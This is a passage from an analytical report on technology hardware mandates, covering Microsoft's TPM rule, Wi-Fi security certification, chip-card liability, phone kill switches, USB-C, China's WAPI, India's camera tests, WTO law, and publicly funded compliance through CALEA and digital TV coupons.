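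Owners of PCs that could not upgrade could keep using Windows 10. Microsoft called it "the right choice" for them in *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements* (2021) and promised to support it until 14 October 2025. The company later refused to speed up the move to Windows 11 by relaxing the TPM requirement. At the time, Windows 10 still had 62 per cent of desktop Windows users and Windows 11 had 35 per cent, according to ITPro's *Microsoft refuses to back down on Windows 11 hardware requirements*.

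Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 on the promised date. Windows 10 PCs still work, but they no longer get routine security fixes, according to Microsoft's *End of support for Windows 10, Windows 8.1 and Windows 7*. This matters little on the first day but more as attackers find new flaws. A Blu-ray player with revoked keys similarly keeps working but becomes less useful over time.

### How many PCs Windows 11 shut out

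Estimates of the number of PCs that cannot run Windows 11 range from about 240 million to 500 million. Almost two years before Windows 10 support ended, the market research firm Canalys forecast in *The end of Windows 10 support* that about a fifth of PCs, or 240 million, would become electronic waste because they could not run Windows 11. It expected many of them to remain usable for years but thought hardly anyone would buy them second-hand without free security updates.

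Jeffrey Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, gave a higher figure in November 2025. Windows Latest (2025) quoted him as saying that about 500 million of the world's 1.5 billion Windows PCs could not run Windows 11, and that another 500 million could but had not upgraded.

Both numbers are rough. Canalys forecast how many machines people would discard, while Clarke described machines still in use. Clarke said the incompatible PCs were four years old, but he may have meant four years or older, since that age would date them to about 2021, when many new PCs could run Windows 11. Neither figure separates PCs without a TPM from PCs that failed another requirement, such as a recent enough processor, so the TPM rule alone shut out fewer machines than these totals suggest.

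The other 500 million PCs Clarke mentioned met the hardware requirement, but their owners hadn't upgraded. A platform's owner can stop new software from running on machines that lack a feature, but that puts little pressure on people who are content with the old software.

The owners of excluded PCs bore most of the cost, while PC makers stood to gain. On the same call, Dell Technologies (2025) told investors that the large number of PCs not yet upgraded to Windows 11 was helping sustain demand for replacements. A manufacturer is more likely to accept a requirement that gives its customers a reason to buy a new machine.

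### Paying to stay on Windows 10

Microsoft let owners delay the change through its Extended Security Updates programme. Home users could join by paying $30, redeeming 1,000 points from Microsoft's loyalty scheme, or synchronizing the PC's settings with a Microsoft account for free. One licence covers up to ten devices. Businesses had to pay more, starting at $61 per device and rising over as many as three years, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 10 support quietly extended until Oct 2027* (2026).

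Home users were due to lose these updates on 13 October 2026, but in June 2026 Microsoft extended them until 12 October 2027. It changed its support documents and added an editor's note to an existing blog post. Help Net Security's *Microsoft gives Windows 10 users an unexpected extra year* (2026) reported that there was no formal announcement. Microsoft said it wanted to give customers more time to move to a new PC.

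The extension protected many people from security flaws. But anyone who had already bought a new PC to meet the October 2026 deadline had spent the money a year earlier than necessary. If deadlines are often extended, people will start to assume the next one will be too, and wait.

### Exceptions for cash machines, servers and China

Microsoft also exempted some kinds of machine. The TPM is optional in Windows 11 IoT Enterprise LTSC 2024, an edition for fixed-purpose devices such as cash machines, shop tills and factory controllers. Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 LTSC 2024 arrives making TPM and Secure Boot optional* described this edition as a full version of Windows Enterprise, so the exemption depends on the machine's purpose rather than technical need. The TPM was also optional in Windows Server 2016, except on servers used for one security service.

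China was a harder case because its own rules conflicted with Microsoft's. *Introduction to the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (Li and Liu, 2015) explained that products whose core function was encryption, such as TPM chips, could be sold there only if the state had certified them. Foreign encryption products could not lawfully be sold at all.

Version 1.2 of the TPM standard was tied to a few specified algorithms, whereas version 2.0 allows a choice, including three Chinese ones. China was among the countries that supported version 2.0 as an international standard, according to Microsoft's *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption* (2015). With version 2.0, a Chinese company could make a chip that satisfied both Microsoft and the Chinese government. The blogger kurtsh (2019), in *INFO*, relayed Microsoft staff's explanation that the company's Surface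 computers contained such a chip only in China.

This did not solve the problem for every PC. When Windows 11 came out, many people in China could not install it because their machines had no TPM, according to Ye's *How a banned encryption chip is stopping China from running Windows 11*. One user complained that Dell had left the TPM out of laptops sold there to comply with Chinese policy. An analyst cited in Carnevale's *China can't run Windows 11 because foreign TPM chips are banned* said that Microsoft was avoiding its own requirement in certain Chinese and Russian cases, though not for ordinary consumers.

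Machines for China therefore had different components, and sometimes the rule itself was different. Microsoft could require a TPM in most countries without asking any government, but to keep selling in China it had to accept a chip approved by the Chinese state. Such a chip may meet the same published standard as a foreign one, but a buyer who distrusts its maker or certifier will not consider it as secure.

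### Encryption as the price of a Wi-Fi logo

The Wi-Fi Alliance began certifying products in March 2000, mainly to show that equipment from different makers would work together. The first encryption method for Wi-Fi, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), proved easy to break. The Alliance introduced a replacement, Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), and required it for certification from September 2003, according to a release carried by Presseportal.

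The Wi-Fi Alliance then repeated the process with a stronger version, WPA2. Makers could get products certified for WPA2 from September 2004, and the Alliance required it in all newly certified products from 13 March 2006. By then, nearly 600 products had been certified for WPA2, according to the Alliance's *WPA2™ Security Now Mandatory for Wi-Fi CERTIFIED™ Products* (2006). The 18-month optional period gave makers time to work out how to support WPA2 and showed the Alliance that many of them could.

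The logo was valuable mainly because Wi-Fi equipment has little use unless it connects to other equipment. The Alliance claimed that certification was the only way to be sure products from different makers, or even from the same maker, would work together. A shop that stocked certified routers could expect fewer returns. Mobile carriers had a similar interest once phones began to include Wi-Fi. In April 2006 the Alliance and CTIA, the American wireless industry association, agreed to define certification tests for such phones, as listed in Wi-Fi Alliance's *Press releases*.

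Some buyers also used the logo to judge security. In eWeek's *Wi-Fi Alliance to Promote WLAN Security*, the technology chief of a New York legal-aid organization said he looked for the sticker to check that a device supported WPA, so he could reject unsuitable products faster. The logo thus gave makers a commercial reason to include WPA, which many customers would not have known to ask for.

The new rule does not seem to have driven makers away from certification. The Alliance had certified more than 2,500 products by March 2006 and certified its 3,000th that August. It had more than 250 member companies, which means that many of the makers bound by the requirement belonged to the body that set it.

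A maker could still sell a router without the Wi-Fi Alliance's logo, because the FCC's equipment authorization covered radio emissions, not encryption quality. A router that followed the public standard could connect to certified laptops, and its owner might never notice the difference. A maker that competed only on price, or sold to people who did not look for the logo, therefore lost little by skipping certification. Products certified before the deadline also stayed in use.

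The rule guaranteed only that the encryption was available on certified products. The owner of a WPA2 router could set it to accept the older WPA, or run a network with no password. Microsoft's 2016 rule was stricter in this respect, because PC makers had to switch the TPM on as well as include it.

### Making the side without a chip pay

Payment-card networks such as Visa and Mastercard control access to card payments, which almost every shop needs to accept. They already required card terminals to pass certification before shops could use them. But to replace the magnetic stripe with the chip in the United States, they relied on changing who paid for fraud.

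A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip creates a new code for each transaction, which a copied stripe cannot supply. Chips only help if the bank issues a chip card and the shop has a terminal that reads it. The bank that issued the card generally bore the loss from a counterfeit, so a shop that paid for a new terminal was mainly saving the bank money.

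From October 2015, card networks made whichever side lacked chip equipment bear the loss from counterfeit cards used in shops. If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only the stripe, the loss moved to the shop's side. The shop could keep its old terminal, but it had to weigh the price of a new one against its own fraud losses.

In a hypothetical example, a new terminal costs $500. An electronics shop that expects to lose $4,000 a year to counterfeit cards would recover that in less than seven weeks. A café that expects to lose $20 a year would need 25 years, so it may reasonably keep its old terminal. This incentive reduces fraud efficiently, because the shops that criminals target most have the strongest reason to switch, but it is a poor way to get a feature into every terminal.

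Merchants generally had to pay for the terminals and their installation. The networks gave petrol stations a later deadline because replacing the card readers in pumps was expensive, and then postponed that deadline too.

Chip terminals spread in the following years, and counterfeit fraud fell at the shops that used them. This drop is weaker evidence that card fraud fell overall, because a chip does not stop criminals from using stolen card numbers on websites. Those who could no longer use copied cards in shops had a reason to move online.

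### Speed, reach and accountability

Private bodies can set requirements quickly. The Wi-Fi Alliance made WPA2 mandatory after 18 months as an option, whereas the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, will not apply in full until December 2027. Replacing equipment takes much longer than writing the rule. Clarke estimated that a third of Windows PCs still could not run Windows 11 more than nine years after Microsoft's 2016 deadline.

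The reach of each requirement depended on how much companies needed what the platform could withhold. Most PC makers needed Windows, so Microsoft's rule applied to them even if their factories were abroad. Apple, whose Macs run its own operating system, did not need Windows, and companies selling PCs with Linux did not need it either. The Wi-Fi logo was easier to do without, since an unlicensed rival could still make a working product. Large cloud companies could similarly require a feature in the chips they buy, but only suppliers that wanted their business would have to comply.

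The people who bore the costs had few formal ways to object. Hikvision could challenge the FCC in court and force it to rewrite an overly broad definition. The owner of a five-year-old PC had no comparable way to challenge Microsoft's choice of processors, and Microsoft earns money from Windows on new PCs. Router makers could at least join the Wi-Fi Alliance. Shops had to buy terminals under rules set by the card networks, which did not have to pay for them.

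Private bodies can also relax their rules without justifying the change to a court or legislature. Microsoft moved the end of Windows 10 security updates by editing its web pages. The FCC has postponed requirements too, for instance by letting makers of banned routers keep issuing software updates until 2029, but it did so through published waivers. Microsoft has so far been firmer about hardware, and its *Windows 11 System Requirements* still lists TPM 2.0.

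## When one country's hardware rule reaches makers elsewhere, and when it fails

When a country requires a new hardware feature, a maker that sells in many countries can put it in every unit, build a separate version for that country, or stop selling there. Microsoft built a separate version of its Surface computers for China, with a Chinese security chip. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU. A country's rule changes the products sold elsewhere only when makers decide that selling one version everywhere is better for business.

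### When one version is cheaper than two

Suppose a maker sells 10 million devices a year, 2 million of them in a country that requires a new part (invented figures). Making a separate version for that country would add $5 million a year in design, testing and stock costs. If the part costs 50 cents, adding it to the 8 million devices sold elsewhere costs $4 million, so the maker saves money by building one version. If the part costs $1, adding it to those devices costs $8 million, and building two versions is cheaper.

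A larger regulated market makes selling a single version worldwide more attractive to manufacturers, because fewer devices carry the required part unnecessarily. It also makes leaving that market more expensive. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of European rules through such market pressure the "Brussels effect". Mutual recognition, like that under the UN vehicle agreement, can also help a rule spread, since one set of tests then counts in several countries.

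The calculation changes if the feature puts off buyers elsewhere, because the maker then loses sales as well as paying for the part. It also changes if the maker can control the feature through software, because it can then fit the same hardware everywhere and switch the feature on only where the law requires it. Another government may also object to the feature, as China has to the idea of tracking in American chips.

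### Anti-theft locks on smartphones

In 2013, prosecutors in New York and San Francisco began pressing phone makers to add a "kill switch", which would make a stolen phone useless to the thief. The industry was reluctant at first, according to the Star Tribune, but in April 2014 it promised to install the technology by 2015. The pledge covered a "baseline anti-theft tool" in handsets sold in the United States, Silicon UK reported.

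Minnesota passed the first state law a month later. It applied to smartphones made from July 2015 onward and sold in the state, according to the summary in Minnesota House Research Department's *Chapter 241* (2014). These phones had to have an anti-theft function or be able to download one, at no cost to the buyer. MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotas?* (2014) reported The Verge's criticism that the law was toothless because it did not specify what the function had to do. A maker that kept the industry's pledge would have had to change little to comply.

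The California Senate's *SB 962* (2014) went further, requiring any phone made after 1 July 2015 to contain the lock when it was sold. The phone also had to prompt its owner to turn the lock on during set-up, and the lock had to survive a factory reset. Anyone who knowingly sold a phone without the lock could face a penalty of $500 to $2,500, more than many phones cost. California Business and Professions Code *Section 22761* (2017) covered only phones that could use LTE or a later network standard, so makers could still sell simpler phones without a lock.

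Neither state could make Apple or Samsung fit the lock to phones sold in Texas or France. But the lock was mostly software, owners could turn it off, and few honest buyers would object to it. A California-only version would have saved makers very little. It would also have worked less well, because thieves can carry phones across state lines.

The laws were probably only part of the reason the lock spread. Apple introduced its version, Activation Lock, worldwide in September 2013, before either state passed its law. Google added a similar lock to Android in March 2015, after California's governor signed the bill but before the deadline. The threat of legislation may have hurried both companies, but customers wanted protection from theft anyway.

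In February 2015, officials announced that iPhone thefts had fallen by 40 per cent in San Francisco and 25 per cent in New York in the year after Apple introduced its lock. Smartphone thefts in London had halved. These falls came before the state laws took effect, so they are evidence about the lock rather than the mandates. Thefts could also have fallen for other reasons, such as changes in policing or in the price of second-hand phones.

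A comparison between brands gives somewhat better evidence. Figures that New York's attorney general published in June 2014 showed thefts of Samsung phones rising in the same three cities while iPhone thefts fell. This suggests that the lock discouraged thieves, but also that some of them stole other phones instead. If so, one company's lock helped the public less than the fall in iPhone thefts implied, and a rule covering every maker could have added more.

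### The common charger

The EU first tried to standardize phone chargers by agreement. In 2009, the main phone makers promised to support a common charger based on the micro-USB connector. The agreement allowed adapters, so Apple could keep its own connector on the iPhone and offer an adapter to people who wanted one.

A 2022 directive closed that route. From 28 December 2024, phones, tablets, cameras and several other kinds of portable device needed a USB-C socket to go on sale in the EU. Laptops followed on 28 April 2026. The rule applies only to devices that can charge by cable, so a phone that charged only wirelessly would not need the socket.

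Apple had argued that requiring one connector would hold back innovation, but in October 2022 its marketing chief said the company would have to comply. Apple switched to USB-C worldwide with the iPhone 15 in September 2023, 15 months before the deadline. American customers therefore got the new port although no American law required it.

An iPhone with a different socket for Europe would have needed its own internal parts, cables and accessories. The EU was also too large a market for Apple to abandon. Apple does build regional versions when it sees a benefit. Since 2022, it has sold iPhones without a physical SIM slot in the United States while keeping the slot in most other countries. But it had little to gain from making a second version with a different charging socket. Many of its tablets and laptops already used USB-C, so it might have changed the iPhone eventually even without the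 directive.

The spread was less complete for older models. Apple stopped selling the iPhone 14 and the iPhone SE in the EU as the deadline arrived, but kept selling them elsewhere for a while. Like Porsche, it judged that redesigning a product near the end of its life was not worth the expense.

### China's wireless encryption standard

China's attempt to impose its own Wi-Fi security began with a reasonable complaint. The original encryption for Wi-Fi was easy to break, and China said that the weakness of the international standard threatened its national security, as eWeek reported. Its alternative was called WAPI, short for WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure. (A WLAN is a wireless local network, such as Wi-Fi.)

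China issued two standards containing WAPI, a Wi-Fi security method, in May 2003 and planned to make them compulsory on 1 December, according to a timeline by Rollins, who worked for an American technology trade association. In November, after months of talks with the industry, the government postponed the date to June 2004. InternetNews' *New China Security Fragments Wi-Fi Future* reported that the rule covered Wi-Fi equipment made in China as well as equipment sold there. No other country used WAPI, and it was incompatible with the security methods in existing Wi-Fi products.

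Foreign makers also could not build the feature from the standard alone. Eastwood told an American National Standards Institute conference that China had disclosed the encryption algorithm only to selected domestic companies, including Huawei, ZTE and Legend. In December 2003, the government published the list of companies that foreign makers had to use as production partners. A foreign maker had no guarantee of finding a partner, according to the Consortium Standards Bulletin (2019). Western chip companies feared having to share valuable designs with firms that could become competitors.

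Intel refused. It had reportedly spent more than $300 million promoting Centrino, a set of laptop chips that included Wi-Fi, and it said it would stop selling the affected chips in China when the rule took effect. Broadcom made the same threat, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Top US Officials Successfully Defend IEEE's WiFi Standard*. Accounts differ on how Texas Instruments responded. The Consortium Standards Bulletin and eWeek listed it among the companies that refused, while InternetNews' *Intel Tells China* reported that Texas Instruments and another chip maker, Atheros, would fully support WAPI.

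The threat was credible partly because Wi-Fi was still little known in China, so Intel would have given up few immediate sales of wireless chips. But Chinese computer makers would have lost access to a popular set of laptop parts. Intel still took a risk, since China was already the world's second-largest PC market.

Makers could evidently add WAPI to some products. According to Network Computing's *First Chinese WAPI Products Released* (2004), the Chinese company IWNCOMM was due to release the first compliant network cards and access points on 8 April 2004, and Founder Technology, also Chinese, had already issued software upgrades. So the compulsory partnerships were probably a bigger obstacle for foreign makers than the engineering.

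In March, US Secretary of State Colin Powell, Commerce Secretary Donald Evans and Trade Representative Robert Zoellick took up the companies' case in a joint letter to two Chinese vice premiers. They argued that forcing companies to work with Chinese vendors was "inconsistent with China's WTO (World Trade Organization) commitments". Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, read the letter as an implicit threat to bring a WTO case. In early April, the US trade office named WAPI one of the greatest obstacles to open competition in telecommunications, according to Converge Digest's *China backs down on wireless*.

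At talks in Washington later that month, China agreed to suspend WAPI indefinitely as a compulsory standard, the US trade office (USTR) announced. CIO's *China agrees to drop WAPI standard* reports that China would revise the standard with comments from Chinese and foreign companies, and that there was no longer a deadline. The companies' refusal and the government's pressure came so close together that nobody can tell whether either would have succeeded alone.

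The WAPI requirement later returned in a milder form. China published the algorithm in 2006, so foreign makers no longer needed a Chinese partner to obtain it. By the end of 2009, Chinese regulators were approving mobile phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI. Apple, whose first official iPhones in China had no Wi-Fi, added WAPI to a version for that market in 2010. The rule bound foreign makers in China but did not spread WAPI to the rest of the world, because makers could include it beside ordinary Wi-Fi security and leave it out of phones for other countries.

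### India's tests for surveillance cameras

India has used a similar condition with more success. In April 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology added security requirements for surveillance cameras to an existing registration scheme, according to Khaitan & Co's *Sharper Watch*. The rule was due to take effect that October, but the ministry's *Extension in timelines for the implementation of the Electronics and Information Technology* (2024) moved the deadline to 9 April 2025.

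India requires cameras to have tamper-proof cases, encryption and defences against malware. Makers must submit each model to a government-approved laboratory, along with reports from software tools that check its source code (the instructions its programmers wrote). Laboratories can ask for the code itself if the camera uses a proprietary communication method. Indian officials can also inspect foreign factories.

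A Reuters investigation, carried in Firstpost's *India makes software, hardware testing mandatory for CCTVs amid Chinese spying concerns* (2025), found that many makers were not ready. Six days before the deadline, executives from 17 Indian and foreign companies met officials, and many asked for a delay, which the government refused. By 28 May, 342 applications were pending, but the laboratories could review only 28 at a time. They had finished testing for 35 of the applications, only one from a foreign company. One Delhi retailer said his revenue had halved in a month because approvals were so slow.

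A government memorandum of May 2025 let sellers keep selling cameras made or imported before the deadline. The ministry withdrew this relief from 1 April 2026, according to Elitas RCS's *Withdrawal of ER Compliance Extension for CCTV Camera Security*. Some reports therefore give 2026 as the start of the rule, but it took effect for newly made cameras a year earlier.

Chinese companies seem to face obstacles that they cannot remove by improving their cameras, even though the rule names no country. In April 2025, Xiaomi said officials would not proceed with its test until it supplied more details about two contract manufacturers in China. The laboratory had told Xiaomi this requirement applied to applications from countries sharing a land border with India. Industry executives later said the government was refusing to certify Hikvision, Dahua and TP-Link, and other companies' cameras with Chinese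 chipsets, according to Free Press Journal's *India’s New CCTV Component Norms May End Chinese Presence From Market* (2026).

Hikvision and Dahua had 30 per cent of the Indian market in 2025, and the Indian brand CP Plus had 48 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research. By February 2026, Indian companies had more than 80 per cent, according to Free Press Journal's *India To Ban Chinese Hikvision, Dahua & TP-Link CCTV Cameras*. These figures may not measure exactly the same market, but Indian companies clearly gained share. In September, Das Gupta's *Homegrown firms rush to fill network camera gap as Chinese players blocked* described the Chinese companies as effectively shut out. By then, camera makers had moved their chip purchases from China to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Singapore.

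Online sales were harder to stop. In the week before 1 October 2026, Reuters checked about 770 internet camera listings on Amazon and Flipkart in India and found that more than 700 were for models missing from the official database. They included Hikvision and Dahua cameras, according to CNA's *Amazon, Walmart's Flipkart launch review of unlicensed security camera listings*. The platforms began removing listings after Reuters asked about them. The count makes official market shares a less reliable measure of what is entering Indian homes, although it does not show how many cameras people bought.

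An Indian label also doesn't guarantee Indian electronics. Singh, in *Intelligence Agencies Flag Security Risks In ‘Made In India’ CCTV Cameras*, reported that intelligence agencies had warned about Chinese processors and firmware in cameras sold under Indian brands. The United States had the same problem when it banned Huawei's equipment but didn't at first ban other companies' devices containing Huawei's chips.

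### What trade law allows

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers compulsory rules about a product's characteristics, so it applies to most hardware mandates. It lets countries require features but limits how they do so. Under Article 2, a rule must not treat imports worse than similar domestic goods, or goods from one member worse than those from another. It also must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as national security. Where a relevant international standard exists, governments must generally base their rules on it unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate.

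WAPI was vulnerable on several of these points. China gave the algorithm only to domestic companies, and an international Wi-Fi standard already existed, although China could argue that its security was inadequate. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it had also promised not to require technology transfer as a condition of importing. No WTO panel ruled on WAPI, because China suspended it first.

A rule can break the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade even if it never mentions nationality. In 2012, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against a US ban on flavoured cigarettes that covered clove cigarettes, mostly from Indonesia, but exempted menthol ones, mostly made in America. China could make a similar argument about India's camera tests if officials really are refusing Chinese products that meet the published requirements. India would reply that the origin of a camera's chips affects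 its security. India's earlier rule for cameras bought by the government was harder to challenge, because the agreement does not cover specifications that public bodies set for their own purchases.

A government can also invoke the security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods. This exception lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". It also covers trade in goods that supply a military establishment. Lawyers disagree about whether the exception applies to the agreement on technical barriers, which has no equivalent general clause.

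The United States has long argued that each country may judge for itself when the security exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over goods in transit. It held that panels can check whether an emergency exists, but left governments wide discretion over what they need to do about it. In 2022, other panels rejected American security defences for tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the United States appealed.

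The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. A panel's ruling does not become binding while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses a case over a hardware mandate can appeal and keep the mandate in force, unless both sides have agreed to another form of appeal. The threat of a case is probably less effective today than it was against WAPI, which leaves governments more dependent on negotiation and retaliation.

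## Paying for compliance with public money: wiretap capability and digital television

Makers or their customers paid for most of the features described so far. But the US Congress authorized $500 million of public money towards the cost of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which required telephone companies to make their networks ready for police wiretaps. By 2006 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which ran the programme, had spent about $450 million. It estimated that the new features worked on only 10 to 20 per cent of the switches (computers that direct calls) in the landline network.

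In 2008 and 2009 the government paid buyers instead, by giving households coupons towards boxes that let old televisions receive digital broadcasts. People used about 35 million coupons in less than two years.

### What switches had to do, and who paid

Federal law already required telephone carriers to help with lawful wiretaps, but it had not settled whether they also had to design their networks to make wiretaps possible. The question began to matter as mobile phones, call forwarding and conference calls spread, because a forwarded call may never reach the line that police are tapping.

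Under CALEA, a carrier must be able to isolate the content of a suspect's calls, identify the numbers at each end, and deliver both to police at a location outside its premises. It must do this without alerting the suspect or exposing other people's calls. The Act did not expand police authority to intercept calls.

Who paid depended on when the carrier installed the equipment. Section 1008 of title 47 of the U.S. Code, *Payment of costs of telecommunications carriers to comply with capability requirements*, lets the Attorney General pay all reasonable costs of modifying equipment in place by 1 January 1995. If the government does not pay, the law treats that equipment as compliant until the carrier replaces or significantly upgrades it. Carriers had to pay to make later equipment comply.

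A carrier could ask the FCC to rule that compliance was not "reasonably achievable" for its newer equipment because it was too costly, too complex or both. If the FCC agreed, the Attorney General could either pay the extra cost or leave the equipment as it was. The FCC's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* set out in 1999 how this test would be applied. In 2004 the FCC proposed making the test stricter by requiring a carrier that claimed no suitable product existed to show that it had negotiated persistently with manufacturers to get one. By 2006 the FCC had never ruled in a carrier's favour under the test, and had instead granted hundreds of temporary extensions under another section.

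The $500 million was a compromise between estimates that generally were not based on formal engineering analysis. Before the Act passed, the industry estimated the cost at $3 billion to $5 billion, while the FBI's director estimated $500 million to $1 billion. Congress was slow to provide the money, and almost 80 per cent of it arrived in the 2000 and 2001 budget years.

### Buying software from five makers

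Five manufacturers accounted for over 90 per cent of the country's telephone equipment lines, while about 1,400 carriers asked for more time to comply in 2000 alone. The FBI therefore bought a nationwide software licence from each manufacturer rather than reimbursing each carrier separately. Any carrier with that manufacturer's switches could then get the software free. The FBI paid for software because it expected this to be the carriers' largest cost.

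The Inspector General of the Department of Justice, the FBI's parent department, audited the spending every two years. The table gives the sums the FBI had paid or committed by late 2003, according to the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004). The second column covers later software that sent intercepted calls to police over ordinary telephone lines, so they did not have to order special ones.

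| Manufacturer | Main licences ($ million) | Later software ($ million) | Total, rounded by the auditors ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent | 170 | 19.6 | 189 |
| Nortel | 102 | 10.7 | 113 |
| Siemens | 40 | 19.8 | 60 |
| Motorola | 55 | None | 55 |
| AG Communications | 30 | None | 30 |

The FBI's lawyers saw another advantage in paying the manufacturers directly. A carrier that expected the government to cover its bill would have had little reason to bargain, so the manufacturers could have charged it a high price. The FBI could also offer each manufacturer one very large order. Together the manufacturers first asked for $734 million and settled for about $447 million. That discount is weak evidence of a good price, because a seller that expects to bargain can start with a high price.

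The negotiations with Nortel show how little power the FBI had. Nortel's price fell in three steps from $207 million to $101.8 million, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2000). The government first estimated the development cost at $47.2 million and later at $36 million. Adding the 20 per cent profit that the FBI allowed brings the lower estimate to about $43 million, less than half the final price. The price also covered testing and extended support, so the two figures are not exactly comparable.

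Nortel refused to provide enough cost data to justify its price, and the law did not require it to. The FBI had no competing offer to compare with Nortel's, and carriers could hardly replace thousands of switches to get cheaper wiretap software. The head of the FBI's finance division wrote that he could not "make a determination of reasonable charge for the Nortel offer", but the FBI's director approved the deal.

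The FBI had some good reasons to accept. Nortel promised not to raise the price if the FCC later required more features, and small carriers would get the software free. But the FBI also noted that some members of Congress wanted to move the money to other programmes, and that Nortel's offer was the only current way to commit it. That pressure would have made the offer harder to refuse. CALEA required manufacturers to supply the features at "a reasonable charge", but without cost data the auditors could not judge whether the prices were reasonable.

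### Why so few switches complied

The programme started slowly. Eighteen months after the Act passed, GAO's *Status of CALEA Implementation* (1996) found that the FBI had not finalized its requirements or paid any carrier. The industry published a technical standard in December 1997 but left out nine features the FBI wanted, such as the ability to hear the other people on a conference call while the suspect was on hold. The FCC ordered carriers to provide six of the nine in 1999. The industry appealed, and the dispute lasted until April 2002. Meanwhile, the FCC postponed the deadline from October 1998 to June 2000, and then gave many carriers until June 2002 or later.

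After the licences were bought, carriers still had to install the software, switch it on, set up security procedures and sometimes add hardware. By the time of the 2004 audit, about 39 per cent of older landline switches and 51 per cent of newer ones had the software installed, but the FBI estimated that carriers had activated it on only 10 to 20 per cent of landline equipment. It estimated that they had activated it on about 50 per cent of older mobile switches and 90 per cent of newer ones.

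The FBI gave the same estimates two years later. In DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), the auditors said they could not confirm that the estimates were accurate, because carriers did not have to report their compliance and even the FCC did not know how many carriers existed. Five landline carriers told the auditors that all 1,285 of their post-1995 switches complied, but only 39 per cent of their 4,135 older switches did. One carrier had not made any of its 1,900 older switches compliant.

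The carriers with non-compliant switches said they were waiting for the FBI to pay for activation. Their figures are self-reported and much higher than the FBI's estimate for the whole landline network, so the exact percentages are doubtful. But the slow technical standards don't easily explain the gap between old and new switches, because they affected both. Older switches may have been harder to modify, but CALEA also gave their owners a good reason to wait, since they were legally compliant if they did nothing and might be paid to make the changes later.

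The FBI had little money left for these payments after buying the licences. Early proposals from three large carriers added up to more than the entire $500 million, and the FBI rejected them. In September 2005 it agreed to pay two carriers $4.5 million for 1,825 switches, or roughly $2,500 each. At that rate, activating the software on all 11,742 older landline switches counted in the 2004 audit would have cost about $29 million. But other carriers may have had higher costs, and one asked for $170 million.

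Some carriers also objected on technical grounds. SBC, one of the largest, told the FCC that the FBI had judged Siemens's software ready after tests with a small rural carrier whose network was very different from SBC's.

The government could not easily force carriers to comply. A court could fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day, but the older switches were exempt until the FBI agreed to pay, and extensions covered many of the newer ones. The FBI never brought an enforcement case. An industry representative took this as proof that the police had never lost important evidence because of non-compliance. Police agencies replied that they didn't seek a wiretap order when they knew the carrier couldn't carry it out. Nobody kept records of these cases, so the auditors could not tell how much harm the delay had done.

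By then, almost 90 per cent of wiretaps were on mobile phones, and the auditors suggested that the FBI reconsider spending more on landlines. Congress took back $40.3 million in 2007. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008) reports final spending of $451.7 million on licences and only $7.5 million on carriers' activation and testing, with $5,037 left in the fund.

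### Coupons for television viewers

The requirement for digital tuners applied only to new televisions. Millions of older sets would stop receiving full-power stations when analogue broadcasting ended, unless their owners had cable, satellite or a converter box. A 2008 GAO survey suggested that the change could affect up to 35 per cent of American households.

Congress assigned the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to subsidize the boxes. Each household could request two $40 coupons, which expired after three months, and could use only one per box. The boxes were expected to cost about $50, but NTIA's *Outside the Box* (2010) explains that none was on sale at that price when Congress created the programme.

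NTIA therefore had to get manufacturers to make converter boxes. It published technical standards, and manufacturers tested their boxes and sent samples to the FCC's laboratories to be checked. Later the FCC also tested boxes bought in shops. Manufacturers could still sell a box without NTIA's approval, but customers could not use a coupon to buy it. Boxes with extras such as a DVD player did not qualify. The subsidy itself thus gave manufacturers a reason to meet the standards, and NTIA certified more than 190 models.

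The coupons cost far less than the early warning reported in TV Technology's *GAO tells Congress set-top box subsidy could exceed $10 billion* had suggested they might. Viewers redeemed about 35 million of the 64.1 million coupons that NTIA mailed, or 55 per cent, according to TV Technology's *DTV Converter Box Coupon Program Officially Ends*. Those coupons were worth about $1.4 billion. Administration was an additional expense, which Congress had originally capped at $160 million. Redemption ranged from 40 per cent in Hawaii to 64 per cent in Iowa, according to TV Technology's *$500 million in DTV coupons unused*.

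The low redemption rate first caused a shortage of funds and later left a surplus. NTIA had to reserve $40 for every coupon until someone redeemed it or it expired. In mid-January 2009, a month before the planned switch-off, it had no funds available and a waiting list of 2.1 million coupons, while 11 million unused coupons were still valid (TV Technology's *NTIA statistics reveal status of DTV converter coupon program*). Congress postponed the switch-off from February to June and added $650 million to the original $1.5 billion. In the end, about $455 million was left over.

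NTIA also paid for some boxes that people would have bought anyway. It had no reliable way to identify households that depended on an aerial, so it let everyone apply and reserved $450 million for households without pay television. It did not check incomes, because that would have delayed the coupons.

Even so, NTIA avoided the FBI's main difficulties. It did not have to judge any manufacturer's costs, because Congress had fixed the subsidy in advance and the manufacturers competed for customers. Viewers paid the rest of the price, so they had a reason to look for a cheap box. NTIA paid the shop only when a viewer bought a box, whereas the FBI bought licences for software that many carriers never switched on.

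### When public payment is worth the cost

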